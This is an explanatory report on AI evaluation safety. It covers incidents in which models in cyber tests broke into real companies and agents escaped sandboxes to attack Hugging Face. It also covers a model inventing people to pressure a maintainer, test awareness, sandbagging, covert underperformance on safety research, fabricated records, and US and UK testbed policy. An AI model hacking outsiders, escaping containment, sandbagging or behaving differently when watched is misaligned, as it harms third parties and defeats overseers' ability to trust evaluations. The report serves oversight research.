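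In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything.

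Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave if it found an open connection, since most of Anthropic's cyber environments have none. The count was also incomplete, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of records. In August it found a fourth incident in those records, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of test and training, and found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but it now thinks the models were reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

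OpenAI reported that one of Irregular's tests of its models also had an unintended internet connection. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in a single test scenario. A laboratory that hires an outside tester may get a more independent result, but it is also exposed to the tester's mistakes, as are the tester's other customers. The commentary argues that clients should be able to find out, months later, whether their runs used a faulty configuration, which would require the tester to keep a record of the configuration for every run.

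OpenAI's internal tests failed differently. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that had some. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found weaknesses in this service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between them, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

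Many of the agents may have had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Together with AISI's faulty prompts, this is fairly good evidence that unsolvable tasks are a safety hazard as well as a measurement flaw. It doesn't establish how much of the behaviour the tasks caused, since agents with hard tasks also spend longer looking for ways around them.

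OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message system and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by agents brought down the internal service, and the security team repaired it and allowed testing to resume. But the people handling the failure did not know how far the agents' communication had spread. The full investigation began only after another alarm on 19 July. An alert is of limited use if it doesn't reach somebody who understands it and has the authority to stop the tests.

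Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September, even after the repairs, a system in training got out of another supposedly offline environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models until 1 October.

Checking that the connection was closed would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments. It would have made no difference at AISI, where the connection was deliberately open, or in OpenAI's internal tests, where the agents created their own connection. Live monitoring and the ability to end a run could have limited the damage in every case. Such incidents may not be universal, though. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

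### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has made the three changes it promised in August and can resume most of its work. The first is tighter control of internet access, which testers must now justify for each evaluation. The second is monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. The third is a reassessment of how AISI designs its evaluations, including checks that the intended solution to a task works.

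AISI calls this a first phase, and "most" implies that some evaluations were still on hold. Its August report had also promised an audit of past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour. Configuration mistakes also remain possible, as the faulty router in Zero Energy showed.

Outside reviews have progressed unevenly. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face incident in August. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, partly to give them more complete records (METR, 2026). Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this investigation is separate from METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. AISI said in August that it intended METR to review its incident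 too, and that AISI and METR were still settling the scope. The two detailed studies of the model's behaviour that followed in October came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

The companies now also use their own models to look for weaknesses in containment. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model try to escape before an evaluation starts. The attempt should be closely supervised, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI had agents attack its training environment after cutting most of its outside connections. The agents found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access. Some also escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way to communicate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws and extended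 its monitoring.

A search of this kind is necessary because a clean record can't show that containment is good enough. Suppose a laboratory plans 141,006 runs and wants at most a 5% chance of even one breach. If the runs are independent, the chance of a breach in each run must be below

1 − 0.95^(1/141,006), or about 1 in 2.7 million.

The laboratory would need more than eight million runs without a breach to demonstrate this with 95% confidence from experience alone. Real breaches also cluster, because thousands of runs may share the same wrong setting. It makes more sense to look for wrong settings directly, and to have other layers of containment in case the search misses one.

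### Whether European law reaches these tests

So far the laboratories have mostly chosen these standards themselves. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes questions the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October about how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

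Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and several of these tests reached the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well.

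The lawyers' argument seems stronger for a research model that never goes on sale, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, than for models that a company already sells. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from development, and a company that can't contain its models during tests may struggle to show that it has done so. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act regulates a model most lightly at the stage when its safeguards are off and its developer knows least about it.

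### What isolation costs in information

To address the worry about realism, OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world", a large stored collection of web pages that agents can search and read without visiting a live site. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI is applying the new containment to evaluation as well as training, and Engadget reports that the company thinks "most evaluation" doesn't need the live internet. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic enough by controlling each connection individually. Complete physical separation would be stricter, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, doubts that the added security would justify the expense of stationing research teams at data centres around the world.

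The evaluators' answer is largely convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities. Isolation mostly takes options away from an attacker, so a success in isolation, like those in Zero Energy, is still strong evidence of what a model can do. A failure leaves an extra doubt, because the model might have succeeded with something it couldn't download. Testers can reduce this doubt by stocking the sandbox with the tools and documents a human attacker would use, and by checking whether success rates rise when they add more.

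Isolation reduces realism more when a test examines how an agent treats outsiders. A stored web page stays the same whatever the agent does, and there is nobody to deceive. Mythos 5 was able to reach a real stranger, which is how AISI learned that it would invent people to put pressure on one. No responsible tester would set that up on purpose. Testers can simulate the people instead, but by the weakest-link rule, the simulation's realism limits any conclusion about live use. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident this way to test newer models, and is cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulation.

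Some tests will still need a live connection. Anthropic's rules allow this for unreleased models, but only after it has worked out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the tester. A tester who wants internet access for realism should be able to name the conclusion that depends on it and show that a stored copy or a filtered connection would not support that conclusion.

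## Whether the system behaves in the test as it would outside

To predict from a test how a system will behave in use, people rely on an argument with two premises:

1. The system behaved well in the test.
2. It had no reason to behave differently there from how it would in use.
3. So it will behave well in use.

A language model can notice signs that it is being tested and change its behavior in response. Most machines don't do this. A robot's gripper, for example, doesn't press more gently because an engineer is measuring it. This is one reason why alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, are harder than tests of ability. According to AISI, they must determine whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the opportunity, not just whether it can.

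### How much recognition could hide

Suppose a system recognises 96% of tests, never fails when it recognises one, and otherwise fails 5% of the time. Testers would see a failure rate of

0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

If the system never mistakes real use for a test, its true failure rate is 5%, 25 times the rate testers see. It has a 55% chance of getting through 300 test runs without a failure. If it couldn't recognize tests, the chance would be about one in five million. Normally, 300 clean runs would put the failure rate below 1%, but here they only put it below about 25% in situations the system takes to be real. Testers would need about 7,500 clean runs to lower that bound to 1%.

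The size of the error depends on the share of tests that the system doesn't recognise. If it recognises half of them, testers see half the true failure rate. If it recognises 92%, they see about a twelfth, and at 96% they see a twenty-fifth. When recognition is very common, a small improvement in realism can help a lot, since cutting recognition from 96% to 92% doubles the number of failures that testers see.

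This assumes that recognising a test prevents every failure. If it only halves the failure rate in recognised tests, testers see 2.6%, and if it has no effect, they see the true 5%. A system may suspect a test without acting differently, so testers can't tell from the recognition rate alone how misleading a test is.

### What researchers have measured

The 96% comes from a real test covered in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But a model can consider this possibility without believing it, and even a firm belief might not change what it does. The 25-fold error is a worst case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

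Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect of test awareness on behaviour. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scores whether the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge found such a link in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models, as cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). If awareness prevented failures in exactly those 43% of cases, a true failure rate of 5% would appear as 2.85%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether it improves or worsens it.

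A system can behave worse in a test than it would outside. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

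A model's success depended heavily on what it thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning itself for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. This suggests the test is useful for ranking models even though it gives the wrong failure rate.

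When AISI investigated its July incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked a software maintainer, it varied the evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the simulated task just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

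Järviniemi and colleagues also distinguish two beliefs that a single recognition rate would combine. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily, so the test overstates how often it would attack real ones, whereas a model that thinks it is in an alignment evaluation may hold back, so the test understates how often it would attack. In a larger set of simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results its tools returned were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32%. These results don't show how often it would do so if it thought the outsider was real. AISI nevertheless recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. That seems right, since a model that attacks whenever it believes its target is fake is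 dangerous if that belief is often wrong.

Models can find clues in the sandbox that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment in which AISI instructed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out where it was and why. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name, reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. The experiment shows what an agent could discover when told to look, but not what it would notice while doing other work. Testers cannot solve the problem by removing every detail, because an empty environment also suggests a test.

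Models may also learn to think about tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen "metagaming", and found that it increased during training meant to improve capabilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

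### Why tests of ability can fail differently

Tests of ability rely on another argument, that a system can't do a task if it fails after testers have gotten the best performance they could from it. Weak elicitation undermines this argument even if the system doesn't detect that it is being tested and doesn't underperform on purpose.

One common reason a test understates what a system can do is that it limits how much text the system can read and write. In May 2026, AISI reported on cyber tests that limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It had allowed up to 100 million in other experiments. AISI thought the lower limit understated what the models could do, especially the recent ones, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The limit was still useful for comparing models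 under equal conditions.

Test results also depend on which version of a system is tested. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the version AISI had tested a month earlier. That difference could be chance, but the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A failure recorded under the name "Mythos Preview" in April could therefore have misled anyone who relied on it in May.

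Refusals can also lower a score. In another AISI experiment, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off was told to escape from a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that it refused in 64% of episodes and that 45% of its actual attempts in the most weakly protected sandbox succeeded. If both percentages describe the same episodes, it succeeded in about 16% of all episodes. The 45% is the better guide to its ability, because refusing doesn't show that it would have failed. The 16% is closer to how often it would succeed if given the same instruction outside the test, provided it refuses as often there.

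A model that recognizes a test of its abilities can sandbag, meaning it deliberately underperforms to seem less capable. AISI once searched its past test runs for obvious signs of sandbagging and found none, although it did find some test recognition and "soft refusals", according to *White Box Control at UK AISI*. More recently, OpenAI found examples of sandbagging in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Models can also underperform for other reasons. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes OpenAI's finding in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra covertly did less of the work when a task was presented as safety research.

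A small budget, a refusal and sandbagging can all produce the same low score, but testers need different methods to detect each cause. If a score keeps rising as they raise the budget, the old limit was too low. A larger budget wouldn't reveal sandbagging, because the model could underperform at any budget. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and allow safety margins for uncertainty in their assessments (Apollo Research, 2026). Nobody yet has a good basis for choosing how large these margins should be. Successes are less of a problem, because a model that recognises a test still can't complete a task that is beyond its ability.

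### Making a test harder to recognise

Testers can make a test more realistic by basing it on real work. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When the work involves tools, another language model imitates their responses, using a snapshot of the original session's files and records. Financial Express reports that in a simulation covering more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misbehaviour warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

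Such a test uses a real task but simulated tool responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that it is a test. OpenAI also warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This makes it difficult to compare generations. If GPT-6 Astra recognised more of the simulated tasks than its predecessor did, some of its improvement may come from recognising them. When AISI repeated its July incident in simulation, it left GPT-6 Astra's results out of the analysis because the model was too aware of the simulation.

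### Comparing tests with real use

Records of real use are a more direct check, because researchers can compare behaviour inside and outside a test without knowing what the model believed. Hsu and Arnesen made this comparison and found that their test made models look worse. Real use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and then restored limited access.

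The drawback is that people are already using the model by then. Records are also a poor source of evidence about rare failures. If a dangerous opportunity arises in one session out of 100,000 and a model misuses it 5% of the time, researchers should expect one failure in two million sessions, and their monitors might miss it. This method therefore works well for studying common behavior, like respecting warnings, but not for attacks on strangers. OpenAI searches for rare failures with auditing agents, which repeatedly change the task to look for ways to make a model misbehave. The audits have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. These audits show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in use.

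### Examining the model's internal workings

Researchers usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out its steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model could probably also recognize a test without writing that down.

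Testers can ask the model whether it is in a test, but the question may suggest the answer. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies relied on such questions. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified this purpose in 45%. Some of the difference may be recognition that the model never wrote down, and some may be guesses prompted by the question.

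Reading a model's internal states avoids both problems, at least in principle. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that such readings showed Claude Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour, with no trace of this in its written reasoning. But the readings can be wrong too. In AISI's earlier experiments with models that underperformed on purpose, methods for detecting this from internal states worked less well on a larger model and a harder task. A sign that a model recognised a test also doesn't show how that affected its behaviour. To measure the effect, researchers would have to change the internal state, rerun the same scenario and compare the results. They would also need access to the model's weights, which developers rarely give to outsiders.

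### Do newer models behave better, or only recognise tests better?

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to deliberately withhold or distort information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. It also warns that the models might have become better at recognising tests.

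Anthropic and AISI now disagree on the same question. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasons the models gave for not attacking.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not attacking |
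|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero in the last row because it never tried to deliver malicious code. It held back mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so the score does not rule out an attack by a more capable model with the same tendencies.

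Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement as being over whether improved training or awareness of evaluation explains the improvement. AISI is more cautious than this suggests, saying it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment but not ruling that out.

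A rough calculation suggests that training probably helped. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. It would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to bring its attack rate down to 0.3%. Even if it recognised 96%, it would still attack in 2.4% of runs, eight times the rate AISI saw. The newer models' stated reasons for not attacking also fit with better training, although a model only trying to pass the test might give the same reasons.

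The calculation isn't conclusive. Mythos 5.1 may have recognised nearly every test without writing it down, and the few it missed may have been the ones that offered the least temptation. Training and recognition could also each explain part of the improvement. If training explains all of it, Mythos 5.1 would attack an outsider in about 0.3% of comparable real situations, but the rate could be as high as 60% if recognition explains all of it and the model takes those situations to be real.

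## Government testbeds for measuring AI systems

AISI investigated its July incident by rebuilding the scenario and running eight models through it. Doing the same for every new model requires a standing testbed. Several governments have planned testbeds, but some have not been built, and others measure things other than AI behavior.

### The AI Action Plan

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House asks two agencies to invest in testbeds: the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the national laboratories, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research. The testbeds should let researchers try out AI in "secure, real-world settings" such as farms, transport and healthcare, and help them bring new systems to market.

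Developing a product and measuring it are different activities, though one site can serve both. Engineers who adjust a harvesting robot after every bad day are improving it, but to measure its reliability they would have to leave it unchanged long enough to count its failures.

The plan also recommends that NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, publish guidance to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, and that regulatory sandboxes be set up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that CAISI would lead tests of American models for national-security risks and look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. CSET also stresses that the plan's main items are only proposals, limited to what the federal government can do itself.

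The plan recommends an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" for the military. According to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025), the first step is to decide what technology, location, security and resources the facility would need. Breaking Defense could not tell whether it would be a physical site or a simulation, because the plan calls it "virtual" but also mentions geography. The choice would determine what the facility could measure. A simulation could test a drone's software in thousands of encounters, while a physical range could show how dust affects its sensors.

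The Pentagon's approach to testing is also unclear. Air University quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers in several areas, including "test and evaluation", as operational risks. A new team can waive any requirement not set by statute. These waivers could get systems onto a test range sooner or let them skip it.

### What the first year delivered

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work on nine was in progress, and the other 33 were not publicly verifiable. The record was strongest for recommendations that an agency could satisfy by issuing a document, and weaker for those that required building something.

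According to the audit, NSF funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless networks. NSF describes the awards as planning grants worth a little over $2 million in total. Several would add AI to existing sites. The University of Michigan, for example, would upgrade Mcity 2.0, a testbed for automated vehicles, so that researchers could test driving software in complete journeys involving other vehicles, people and roads. This could supply evidence that sandbox results hold in the real world, which Singh and colleagues found lacking for physical systems. But a planning grant pays for a design, so these awards don't show that anybody can run such a test yet.

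NSF also uses the term "test bed" for a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely. The network will cost nearly 200 times as much as the planning grants, but NSF intends it to test and demonstrate new methods for automated science, not to measure the reliability of AI.

DOE had testbeds before the plan, and it lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Most of this equipment is for testing computer hardware, for instance by comparing how fast and efficiently different chips run AI software. The laboratories also use it for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Some testbeds are open to outside researchers, while others are available through joint projects with agencies, universities or companies. DOE also has systems for classified data,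 which few other testers have.

In July 2026, NIST added its own programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the scores should be harder to inflate than those on a public benchmark. But outsiders can't easily check whether the questions are any good.

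### The TEST AI Act of 2025

Two Senate bills would give this work a basis in law. Five senators from both parties introduced one of them, the *TEST AI Act of 2025*, in May 2025. It would require NIST, in coordination with DOE, to run a pilot programme to find out whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards for AI. The pilot would cover only systems that federal agencies use. According to the Office of Senator Durbin (2025), one of the sponsors, the bill would write into law an existing collaboration between NIST and DOE.

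A working group of at most ten people from government, business and universities would advise the two departments. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not join. The group would publish a strategy identifying the standards needed, including those for reliability, capability, security, privacy and the limits within which a system is fit for use. These limits matter because, as with Zero Energy, a result means little without the conditions it applies to.

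The bill sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | Latest day after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and Energy sign a memorandum on sharing staff and facilities | 180 days after enactment | 180 |
| Commerce sets up the working group | 90 days after the memorandum | 270 |
| The group completes its strategy | 1 year after the group begins | 635 |
| NIST develops testbeds that follow the strategy | 2 years after enactment | 730 |
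| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days after the first demonstration is complete | About 910 |

If everyone used all the time allowed, NIST would have 95 days between receiving the strategy and finishing the testbeds. It would probably either miss the deadline or have to start building before it knew what the strategy required. The bill does not specify how much money the work would get, although NIST would report what funding it needs to continue.

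Two and a half years is also a long time in this field. AISI expected Zero Energy to last through 2026, and it did not. Any particular set of tasks in a pilot on the bill's timetable might be too easy by the time Congress read about it. The pilot could still produce sound methods, because ways of counting failures or recording configurations stay useful longer than individual tests.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026

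The second bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, is much broader. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced it in the U.S. Senate in February 2026. It would give CAISI a permanent legal footing and create a testbed programme alongside it. The bill defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise" equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of technologies, including AI systems. The tests should help people evaluate a technology's functionality, trustworthiness, usability and performance.

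This definition includes simulations such as Microsoft's office as well as physical ranges. It doesn't require a testbed to be permanent, so an environment built for a single study could qualify if others could repeat the test.

#### The joint programme

Under section 102, NIST and DOE would have a year to set up a joint programme in coordination with NSF. National laboratories, other federal laboratories, companies and universities could take part. The programme would test what AI systems can and can't do, look for security flaws, and develop reproducible automated tests. NIST and DOE would also have to work out how much computing the tests need and, where practicable, design versions for high, medium and low budgets. Low-budget versions would let more people repeat a test, although AISI has found that a small budget can make a capable agent look weak.

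The programme would give priority to security vulnerabilities, using classified testbeds at the national laboratories if necessary. The bill lists autonomous hacking, flaws in AI software, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, critical infrastructure or energy. Secrecy makes sense because a realistic test of whether a model can help design a weapon may need information that nobody should publish. But it conflicts with the transparency and replicability in the bill's own definition, because only people with clearance can examine or repeat a classified test.

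A separate part of the programme would let vendors voluntarily submit foundation models, and agents and robots built on them, for testing. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks.

After three years, NIST and DOE would judge the programme by how well it had encouraged collaboration and the use of AI. Neither measure would show whether the tests were accurate, since a testbed that passed every product might score well on both. To check accuracy, the agencies would also need to compare test results with failures in use. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law.

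DOE would normally charge NIST and NSF for using its computers and experts, but the bill allows a waiver. A waiver could matter a good deal to CAISI, whose 2026 funding is only about $10 million, according to The Indian Express.

#### Who could see the results

A participating company could designate material it supplied as confidential. That material would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and under section 102 only the company and NIST could see it. NIST and DOE could share aggregated information with companies, the public or other agencies, after removing anything that identified the source.

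These rules give companies a reason to hand over sensitive material. Read literally, however, they would prevent DOE staff from seeing the material they were testing, even though DOE would jointly run the programme and its laboratories might host the classified tests. It is also unclear whether a test result counts as something the company "provided". If it does, a company could keep its own failure secret, and if it doesn't, NIST could publish the result unless another law prevented it.

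Publishing aggregate results may not help outsiders much either, because only a handful of American companies build the most advanced models. If NIST reported that one of five had failed a test, a buyer wouldn't know which to avoid, and the other four would be under suspicion too.

#### Allies and adversaries

CAISI would coordinate with allies and international partners on building testbeds. A separate section of the bill directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology to seek coalitions with "like-minded" governments on AI standards and research. China could not join these coalitions until the U.S. Trade Representative found that it was keeping the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Officials would then have to explain to Congress why cooperation served American security and how they would monitor whether China kept its promises.

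The bill would also bar entities from using CAISI's resources if China, Russia, North Korea or Iran owns, controls or influences them. A government's power over an entity would count even if never used, as long as it could threaten classified information or contracts. Section 102 doesn't repeat this clause for the joint programme.

The bar would still let CAISI test Chinese models. It has already published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. American testers can do this without the developers' help when the weights are public. But a Chinese developer that disputed a result could not rerun the test on CAISI's equipment. If the United States and China ever relied on test results to check an agreement, they would need a different arrangement, because China is the country most likely to doubt an American result.

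### How far the bills have got

Neither bill had become law in the latest available records. In June 2026, LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025* listed referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as that bill's latest action. The official record of the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) shows that it was referred to the same committee on 26 February, and PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed it as "Introduced" in early September.

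The broader bill has failed once before. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), the committee approved a version in 2024, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. A few Republican senators resisted, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the committee that must consider both bills. In the House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, also contains a section on CAISI.

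Much of this work can go ahead without Congress, as DOE's testbeds and CAISI's evaluations show. A law would mainly make the work harder to stop, and CAISI's recent history suggests that this protection would be worth having.

### CAISI and AISI

The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its main work, testing advanced models for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons, stayed largely the same. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so all five leading American laboratories now take part.

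The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

CAISI's position within the government is less secure. Its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was forced out after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. By November, CAISI again had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Less than three months earlier, the Wilson Center had listed CAISI's published evaluations among the plan's successes, although it found no public evidence of how agencies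 used them.

The rules for testing are not public either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. A company in the programme may know the rules, but outsiders can't tell what a model had to do to pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs solely on trust in institutions.

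The British institute has much more money. Since Rishi Sunak's government created it in November 2023, AISI has received £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, The Indian Express reports. That is a total, while CAISI's $10 million is for one year, but even spread over ten years, AISI's money would come to $48 million a year, nearly five times as much as CAISI's. AISI probably spends most of it on people and test environments, since the runs on Zero Energy cost little compared with the months of work that went into building it.

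AISI's roughly 100 employees study the most serious risks from advanced AI, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they report these to the developers, who try to fix them. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies and keeps much of its research private.

AISI has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their models. Its access therefore depends on their goodwill, and a company with something to hide could decline. Companies have so far shown considerable goodwill. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it, and AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

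### Europe's testing facilities

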